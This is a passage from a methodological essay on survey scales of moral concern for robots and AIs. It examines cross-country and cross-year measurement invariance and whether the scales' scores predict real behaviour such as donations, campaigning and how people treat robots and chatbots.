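One word raises country B's score by half a point. If a loading also differed, the error would change with the level of concern. With a loading of 0.25 on the welfare item, people in country B would score one point lower than equally concerned people in country A at a concern level of 4, and two points lower at 8.

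Researchers check for such problems in steps. They first fit a model in which both groups have the same factors but may have different loadings and intercepts (configural invariance). They then force the loadings to be equal (weak or metric invariance), and finally the intercepts too (strong or scalar invariance). If the fit gets much worse at some step, the groups differ on whatever the researchers just forced to be equal. Comparing averages requires the model to still fit after the last step. If only one or two items have loadings or intercepts that differ between groups, researchers can let those differ and estimate the gap in averages from the rest (partial invariance). In the example, they would let the respect item differ and find from the other two that the countries are equally concerned.

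The test detects items that shift relative to one another, so it can't detect a shift that all of them share. If every item in country B had an intercept 1.5 points higher, the model would still fit perfectly, and the gap would appear as a difference in concern of three points between countries B and A (1.5 divided by the loading of 0.5). A national habit of agreeing with statements could produce this result.

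Comparability can't be tested with a single item, because the data give only one difference between two averages, and no calculation can show how much of it comes from the intercepts and how much from the level of concern.

### Where researchers have tested for invariance

The sixteen nested circles, which leave out machines until the last step, are a single item of this kind. They appeared in an international questionnaire on the COVID-19 pandemic that 51,404 people answered. In *Predicting attitudinal and behavioral responses to COVID-19 pandemic using machine learning*, Pavlović, Azevedo and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 69 countries and territories and tested the longer scales for invariance. These scales reached partial strong invariance, sometimes after extensive changes. For a scale of morality as cooperation, the researchers had to drop the items on fairness and property. They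 could not test the moral circle because, they note, no conventional method exists for measures with one or two items.

*Subjective socioeconomic status and income inequality are associated with self-reported morality* reports a check on the ten-item moral identity scale in the 67-country version of the data. The check used alignment, a method that tolerates some differences between countries and looks for the solution with the fewest large ones. About 8.5% of the loadings and 7.8% of the intercepts differed between countries, well below a suggested limit of 25%. This is good evidence for comparing moral identity across countries, but not for comparing responses to the moral circle item, which was in the same questionnaire.

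Sampling also varied by country. Only 25 of the 69 countries had samples that matched the population on age and gender, and these samples included about 43% of the participants. The others had convenience samples. A ranking of countries by the size of their moral circles would therefore reflect differences in translation and recruitment as well as in concern.

There seems to be no published test of whether the Moral Expansiveness Scale works the same way across the 36 countries in *Moral expansiveness around the world*. Such a test would be possible, because the scale has many items. Brock Bastian, one of the scale's creators, also co-wrote *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* (Rudnev, Vauclair and colleagues, 2020), which ran this kind of test on a scale measuring the belief that good and evil are real forces.

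Smaller studies give some reason to doubt that the expansiveness scale would pass. The short form's alpha was much lower among American adults than among Australian students, so its items may be related to each other differently in different groups. In China, the four factors that Zhao and colleagues chose accounted for about 52% of the variance in ratings of their eighteen human entities, and the same model only partly fitted one of their later samples. If the structure varies within one country, comparing totals between countries is hard to justify.

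Moral questionnaires have a mixed record on comparability. According to *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse*, a measure of how health professionals judge patients who misuse drugs or alcohol reached only the first, configural step across California, urban France and urban China. The paper suggests several causes, including culturally specific readings of the items and the use of paper forms in some places and online forms in others. It also cites earlier research in which the Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not converge well across 27 countries. That result matters for robot scales because the Perceived Moral Patiency Scale takes its six factors from the same theory as that questionnaire.

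There seems to be no published test of whether the Moral Concern for Robots Scale, developed in Japan, keeps the same three factors, loadings and intercepts in another language. Until there is one, a researcher who translates the scale can reasonably study differences between people within her own country, but she can't tell whether her country cares more about robots than Japan does. One likely problem is techno-animism, which strongly predicted moral consideration in the 2022 study of Americans. The AIMS items on it drew on research in Japan, and if the belief is more common there, it could raise agreement with some statements about robots much more than with others.

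### When the public's idea of AI changes

Comparing years raises the same problem as comparing countries. An American who read "robots/AIs" may have pictured a film android or a robot vacuum cleaner in 2021 and ChatGPT by 2024. The AIMS reports on the later waves compare averages but include no test of invariance over time.

The mind perception index rose in 2023 mainly because people rated AIs higher on analytical thinking, which hints at a problem with comparing its scores across years. When one item moves much more than the others, either its intercept has changed or the index was already measuring two things. The second explanation is likely here, since other research separates thinking from feeling. In either case, it would be misleading to say that Americans saw more mind in AI without adding that the increase was mainly in analytical thinking.

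It is not always a problem if respondents picture different machines in different years. If a legislator wants to know how the public regards AI today, respondents should answer about whatever AI means to them now. But a higher average does not by itself show that people have become more caring, because it can also rise when more respondents picture a machine that attracts more concern, as in the earlier example of the robot puppy and the vacuum cleaner.

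The AIMS questionnaire partly addresses this problem, because respondents also rated whether animals and the environment deserve to be included in the moral circle, in the same words as for sentient AIs. If agreement rose by the same amount for all three, a likely explanation would be a change in how people answer surveys or in who was sampled. If it rose only for AIs, either concern for them has changed or people now picture something different when they read the term. To tell which, researchers would have to ask about at least one machine described identically in every wave.

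## Whether scores predict what people do

Even if researchers can't compare average scores between countries or years, a scale may still predict who in a single sample will act on their concern. Psychologists have tested this with outcomes that vary in how closely they resemble real behavior. Stated intentions are the easiest to collect, and the early version of the Moral Concern for Robots Scale predicted only those. A hypothetical choice is a little more demanding, because respondents have to weigh one thing against another. Giving real time or money requires them to sacrifice something. The robot scales are ultimately about how people treat actual machines.

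### Policy priorities and imagined sacrifices

Crimston and colleagues tested the Moral Expansiveness Scale against outcomes in five of their six studies. In one, 119 Americans chose between national goals and goals that would benefit distant people, animals or nature. For example, they judged whether it was more important for America to have the best hospitals in the world or for people overseas to get medicines they can't afford. They also rated how likely they were to donate a kidney to each of seven people and to give part of an imagined inheritance to each of six animal and environmental charities.

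Three more studies asked respondents to imagine that a dictator is about to wipe out a group and will spare it only if somebody from his own country volunteers to die instead. Respondents said how many members would have to be at risk before they would volunteer, or that they never would. The groups included people from the respondent's hometown, prisoners, ants and coral reefs.

To test whether the scale predicted anything that older questionnaires did not, the researchers entered the other measures into a regression, then added the moral expansiveness score and recorded how much more variance the model explained. The outcome in the last row of the table is a real act, described below.

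| Outcome | People | Correlation with the scale | Measures already in the model | Variance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting distant people ahead of national interests | 119 | .42 | Demographics, moral foundations, moral identity, universalism | 8% |
| Putting animals and nature ahead of national interests | 119 | .44 | The same | 8% |
| Donating a kidney | 119 | .25 | The same | 4% |
| Giving from an imagined inheritance | 119 | .35 | The same | 3% |
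| Dying to save a group | 289 | .25 | The same, plus belief in an afterlife, social desirability, empathy, identification with humanity, connectedness to nature | 2% |
| Dying to save a group | 91 | .27 | Demographics, afterlife, social desirability, perceived capacity to feel | 5% |
| Dying to save a group | 87 | .23 | Demographics, afterlife, social desirability, perceived warmth, social responsibility | 5% |
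| Joining a letter-writing campaign | 89 | .29 | Demographics, care foundation, moral identity, universalism, empathic concern, connectedness to nature | 7% |

The scale explained additional variance in every study, but the amounts were small, and the largest were for the policy questions, which respondents could answer without giving anything up. Some of the added variance may also be due to qualities the older measures were meant to capture. In the first study, the alphas were .65 for the fairness foundation and .69 for the loyalty foundation. When a control measure contains that much error, the regression removes only part of the influence of the quality it measures, and a later predictor that overlaps with that quality can account for the rest.

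Some older measures, each used alone, also predicted some outcomes about as well as the moral expansiveness scale did. People who relied more on the authority and purity foundations were less likely to put distant people first (correlations of −.44 and −.42), and these correlations were as strong as the scale's. The imagined gifts correlated at .38 with universalism values, .37 with the care foundation, and .35 with moral expansiveness.

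The scale's advantage is that it predicts many outcomes, though each only weakly. The table below gives the correlations, among the 289 respondents, with willingness to die for each group.

| Group to be saved | Moral expansiveness | Empathic concern | Connectedness to nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| People from your hometown | .17 | .29 | −.04 |
| People from Africa | .24 | .33 | −.01 |
| People with an intellectual disability | .18 | .29 | −.02 |
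| Prisoners | .20 | .25 | −.04 |
| Chimpanzees | .19 | .17 | .17 |
| Ants | .11 | −.02 | .10 |
| Coral reefs | .23 | .05 | .20 |
| Redwood trees | .17 | .01 | .13 |

Of these three measures, empathic concern was the best predictor for every human group but was nearly useless for ants, reefs and trees. Connectedness to nature showed the opposite pattern. Measures seem to predict best when their content matches the target, which is a reason to expect a scale written for robots to predict how people treat robots better than a general total would. These results can't test that expectation, because none of the eight groups was a machine.

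The self-sacrifice measure also has problems. Its answer options begin with numbers (1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000), then switch to percentages of the group. In a town of 2,000 people, 10% is 200, so the fourth option is no higher than the third, while 10% of Africa's population is over a hundred million. The researchers excluded anyone who was more willing to die for prisoners than for people from their hometown. This removes careless answers but would also remove a sincere respondent with a brother in prison.

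### When the outcome repeats the scale

Several outcome measures include entities from the scale. The dictator threatened groups that included chimpanzees, redwood trees and coral reefs, which are all on the scale's list. The possible kidney recipients included a charity worker, a refugee and a convicted murderer, who all have counterparts on the list. One policy question was about old-growth forests, which are also on the list.

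Part of each correlation may therefore reflect consistency within one questionnaire. Someone who places coral reefs in the inner circle has accepted a moral obligation to ensure their welfare, so she would contradict herself by refusing to give up anything for them. Ants, which are not on the list, had the weakest correlation with the scale, and it wasn't quite significant. This fits the explanation, but the correlation may also be weak because too few people are willing to die for ants for a questionnaire to predict who they are.

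After the third study, Crimston and colleagues removed the word "sacrifice" from the scale's instructions to reduce the overlap with the outcomes. The correlation with willingness to die was .25 before the change and .27 and .23 after it, so the word made little difference. But the scale and the outcomes still mentioned some of the same entities. Researchers could test the effect of this overlap by recomputing each person's total without the entities that the outcome mentions and seeing how far the correlation falls.

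A general moral concern scale that includes "robots" would almost certainly correlate with an item asking whether the respondent would protect robots, because the two questions are nearly the same. Even a strong correlation could therefore be uninformative.

### What a correlation of .27 means

In their 2018 paper on the short form, Crimston and colleagues randomly gave 518 Americans either the full scale or the ten-item version, then asked them updated versions of the policy and self-sacrifice questions.

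| Outcome | Full scale | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Putting distant people first | .31 | .19 |
| Putting animals and nature first | .34 | .30 |
| Dying to save a group | .24 | .27 |

None of the differences between the two versions was significant, but with about 260 people per version, the comparison could detect only differences of roughly .17 or more. The short form may well be a worse predictor of concern for distant people. The paper describes the short form's correlations as strong, which overstates them.

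Scores on the short form correlate at .27 with willingness to die for others, so they account for about 7% of the variance in the answers (.27 squared is .073). If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 of every 100 people in the top half on moral expansiveness are also in the top half on willingness to die for others, compared with 50 expected by chance.

Random error weakens every correlation, so the true link must be somewhat stronger. The short form had a test-retest reliability of .61 over five weeks, and the self-sacrifice questions had an alpha of .89. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

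true correlation = .27 / √(.61 × .89) = .27 / .74 ≈ .37

Even without any measurement error, moral expansiveness would explain only about 13% of the variance in these hypothetical choices. If we use the short form's alpha of .84 instead of its test-retest reliability, the corrected correlation is .31. The two reliabilities differ because genuine changes of mind over the five weeks lower test-retest reliability but not alpha.

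The corrected figure is useful to a theorist who wants to know how closely two qualities are related. For predicting behaviour from an actual questionnaire, the uncorrected correlation of .27 is the relevant one, because the questionnaire's scores contain measurement error. That figure is a correlation with other answers in the same survey, not with behaviour.

### Stories and videos about robots

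Yamada, Kanda and Arimitsu tested the full Moral Concern for Robots Scale against people's reactions to short scenarios. These have an advantage over the outcomes above because they concern the same kind of entity as the scale. But someone who agrees that robots deserve protection and then disapproves when a character in a story mistreats one has expressed much the same opinion twice. Such results are good evidence that the scale measures what it is meant to, but weaker evidence of how respondents would treat a real robot.

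Research on robot abuse often uses video, which is more vivid than text but leaves participants just as passive. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, a 2025 study of protective responses to robot abuse, participants watched somebody mistreat a robot. They rated emotions such as guilt and contentment from 1 to 7, rated the robot on scales such as "plain" to "weird", and said whether the treatment was morally acceptable. They also answered a single question about whether society should have rules for how people treat robots and whether robots should have legal protection. Someone who wants rules because cruelty makes people callous, or because robots belong to somebody, could say yes to the first half and no to the second.

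*Whether We Care, How We Reason* is closer to a test of prediction because its 201 participants also completed the twenty-item version of the established Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The researchers calculated a progressivism score by subtracting each person's average on loyalty, authority and purity from their average on care and fairness. The outcomes were anger, social distance (how much closeness a person would accept) and written answers about whether the treatment was acceptable and how it would compare with treating an animal the same way. Moral foundations influenced how people reasoned, but written reasoning and self-reported anger can't show whether people with high scores would have intervened.

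*Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Bartneck and colleagues, 2026) measured how people judge stories about the treatment of robots, not how they treat robots themselves. It tested the philosopher Robert Sparrow's claim that being vicious to a robot is a real vice, while being kind to one is not a real virtue. The experiment used forty short stories about people's treatment of robots, ranging from actions that readers found very wrong to actions they found entirely acceptable. Each of 146 American participants read four stories of about the same moral level, rated how virtuous the person in each story was on 24 items, and then rated how permissible the action was on three.

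Wang and colleagues concluded that participants praised kindness as much as they condemned cruelty, and so found no support for Sparrow's view. They based this on the shape of the curve that best related the two ratings, a cubic. Every cubic curve is symmetrical around its midpoint, but that midpoint need not be the point where an action stops being wrong and becomes good, so the shape alone doesn't show that praise and blame are equally strong.

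The permissibility measure also has a puzzling alpha of .288. If that were its true reliability, random error would keep its correlation with the virtue ratings below about .53, but the observed correlations ran from .65 to .70. Most likely the three items don't all measure the same thing, or one of them runs in the opposite direction to the others. If so, their average is hard to interpret. The 24 virtue items, adapted from an established questionnaire on four virtues, formed a single factor, so participants seem to have judged each person simply as good or bad.

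All of these ratings are judgments of other people's behaviour, not observed acts or participants' reports of how they have treated robots. The experiment also included no scale of moral concern. Later tests could still use its stories, since readers have already rated their moral level. A researcher could give participants a scale of concern first and see whether high scorers judge the cruel stories more harshly, though that would again relate one set of opinions to another.

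### Real time and real money

The 2016 studies measured actual behavior only once, in the study shown in the last row of the first table. Australian psychology students completed the Moral Expansiveness Scale and other measures on a computer in a laboratory. They could then look at a campaign by the Nonhuman Rights Project, which was seeking legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee, and write something in support, which the researchers would forward. Students got no extra credit for writing, and the researchers warned them that the campaign's success might disrupt animal farming.

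Crimston and colleagues report that each additional point on the scale raised the likelihood of joining by 6%, though strictly the figure applies to the odds. Scores had a standard deviation of 11.55, so a student one standard deviation above another had about twice the odds of joining (1.06 to the power of 11.55 is 1.96). The confidence interval for one point runs from 1.00 to 1.11, so the true effect of a standard deviation could range from almost nothing to more than tripling the odds. None of the five other questionnaires in the model was a significant predictor by itself, but a sample of 89 can easily miss moderate effects.

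The timing of the procedure weakens the result further. While the students were still completing the questionnaire, the researchers handed them a sheet describing the campaign as "an important cause that has motivated the current research". Some students may therefore have learned that the researchers favoured rights for chimpanzees before deciding where to put a chimpanzee on the scale. Students eager to please them would then have given a higher score and joined the campaign. The researchers could have ruled this out by collecting the scores some weeks before mentioning Tommy.

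Even so, this is better evidence than the dictator scenario, because the students gave up a few minutes of their own time for a chimpanzee they would never meet, and chimpanzees are on the scale. The same design would work for machines if a researcher could find a campaign for AI's interests that participants believed was real.

*Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences* comes closest to testing whether scores predict what people do. Near the end of the survey, participants could give any part of a $2 bonus to one of five organisations: Mercy For Animals and the World Wildlife Fund, which work for animals; the Center on Long-Term Risk; the Center for Reducing Suffering; and the Future of Life Institute. The average gift was 29 cents, with a standard deviation of 53 cents, so most of the money must have come from a minority of participants.

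| Score | Correlation with the amount given |
|---|---|
| Moral expansiveness | .17 |
| Inclusion of AIs in the scope of justice | .15 |
| Support for AI policies | .13 |
| Value of future AIs' feelings | .12 |
| Activism for AI | .10 (not significant) |
| Mind perception, future AIs | .09 (not significant) |
| Value of current AIs' feelings | .06 (not significant) |
| Mind perception, AIs of 2021 | −.03 (not significant) |

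Willingness to campaign for AI correlated at .80 with including AIs in the scope of justice, but at only .10 with the gift. This weak correlation doesn't show that people wouldn't act on their support for AI, because a respondent who cared deeply about AI and little about wildlife had no obvious recipient to choose. Pauketat and Anthis found that the two animal charities received the most, and that the strongest predictor of giving was a diet that restricts animal products.

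The Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering come nearest to helping AI, because both worry about suffering in the far future, which could include the suffering of AI systems. Only donors who knew this could have given for the sake of AI. The Future of Life Institute is best known for warning about the dangers of AI to people, so a gift to it might express fear of AI rather than concern for it. The total given to all five organizations is a rough measure of concern for nonhumans in general. This may be why the general scale, whose twelve entities included a chimpanzee and a chicken, had the highest correlation.

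Even that ranking is uncertain. With 283 people, a correlation of .17 is consistent with a true value from about .05 to .28, and a correlation of .10 with a true value from about −.02 to .21. The psychological and demographic predictors together explained 66% of the variance in activism but only 19% of the variance in gifts. Some of the gap probably arises because the activism scale and many of the predictors measure opinions about AI in the same answer format, while a gift also depends on how much someone needs the two dollars.

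A fairer test would compare AI scores only with gifts to an AI welfare organisation. It would also have to offer an animal charity, since otherwise generous people might give to the AI organisation because it was the only one available.

### A machine in the room

*Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots* describes the 2018 Japanese experiment in which 25 students met a real robot and then learned that it had been disposed of. The experiment measured how far the students reasoned about the robot as having mental states, as a social other and as a moral other, but not how they treated it. They could not have acted on their concern because the robot was already gone when they heard the news.

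The experiment also treated moral concern as the outcome to explain, with the students' expectations of rapport and the robot's behaviour as possible causes, rather than using moral concern to predict what people do. Among students who expected little rapport, those who met a robot that showed relational behaviours were more inclined to treat it as a social other. The abstract reports no such effect on treating it as a moral other. If that difference is real, sociable behaviour may lead people to treat a robot as a social other more readily than as a moral one, but the groups were too small to establish this.

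Wang and colleagues point out that few laboratories could afford to destroy expensive robots or set a house on fire for a study, and that affordable situations would exclude harm to the robot and produce ratings near the middle of the scale. This is a good argument for using stories to compare extreme cruelty with extreme kindness. It matters less for predictive validity, which depends on differences between people, not between acts. Researchers can ask participants to switch off a robot, which costs nothing, or to damage a cheap toy that can be replaced. If some participants hesitate and others don't, researchers can test whether a scale predicts who hesitates.

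Such experiments need more care than surveys because a single act is a poor measure of a person. A participant may hesitate because she is tired, likes the robot's voice or didn't hear the instruction. Suppose that people's true concern correlates at .5 with their general tendency to treat robots well, that the scale has a reliability of .61, and that any two acts by the same person correlate at only .2. The reliability of one act is then .2, and the correlation a researcher can expect to observe is

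.5 × √(.61 × .2) ≈ .17

This happens to equal the correlation between moral expansiveness and the gift of real money. If the researcher observes ten acts and averages them, the reliability of the average rises to .71 by the formula for alpha, and the expected correlation rises to

.5 × √(.61 × .71) ≈ .33

The study with one act would need about 250 participants to have an 80% chance of finding a significant result, and the study with ten acts would need about 70. A laboratory that can bring only a few dozen people to meet a robot should therefore observe many acts by each person. A null result from 25 people who each did one thing would be almost no evidence about the scale.

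Behaviour is harder to fake than an answer on a scale, but it isn't a purer measure of moral concern. A participant who refuses to hit a robot might be protecting it, but she might also be respecting its owner's property or worrying about what the experimenter will think. Christoph Bartneck, one of the researchers behind the 2026 stories, has argued that people should be gentle with robots without feeling sorry for them, and he would presumably refuse too. A participant who cares a lot about robots may still switch one off because an experimenter told her to, or because she assumes it will be unharmed when it is switched back on.

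Researchers can separate some of these reasons by varying the situation. If the robot belongs to the participant, respect for other people's property can't be a reason to hesitate. If the participant believes that nobody is watching, most of the worry about reputation should also disappear. A scale of concern for robots should predict the hesitation that remains, and predict it better than a questionnaire on how much people respect property or obey instructions.

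### Conduct towards chatbots

Chatbots would make repeated measurement much easier, because every exchange leaves a record. With users' consent, a researcher could collect scale scores and then count how often each person insults the system, makes it play a degrading role, wipes its memory or deletes it. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* uses sliders to measure how much moral concern people say ChatGPT and Replika deserve, but these ratings don't show how people treat chatbots at home.

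Logs would also need careful interpretation. Many people are polite out of habit, and some may think that polite requests get better answers. An insult could be a test of the system's limits or irritation at a wrong answer. Deletion may be the most serious thing an ordinary user can do to a companion chatbot, yet people also delete apps to save a subscription fee or break a habit. Deletion would also mean something different to a user who thinks the companion has ceased to exist than to one who thinks the company still runs it on a server, so researchers would have to ask users what they believed they were doing.
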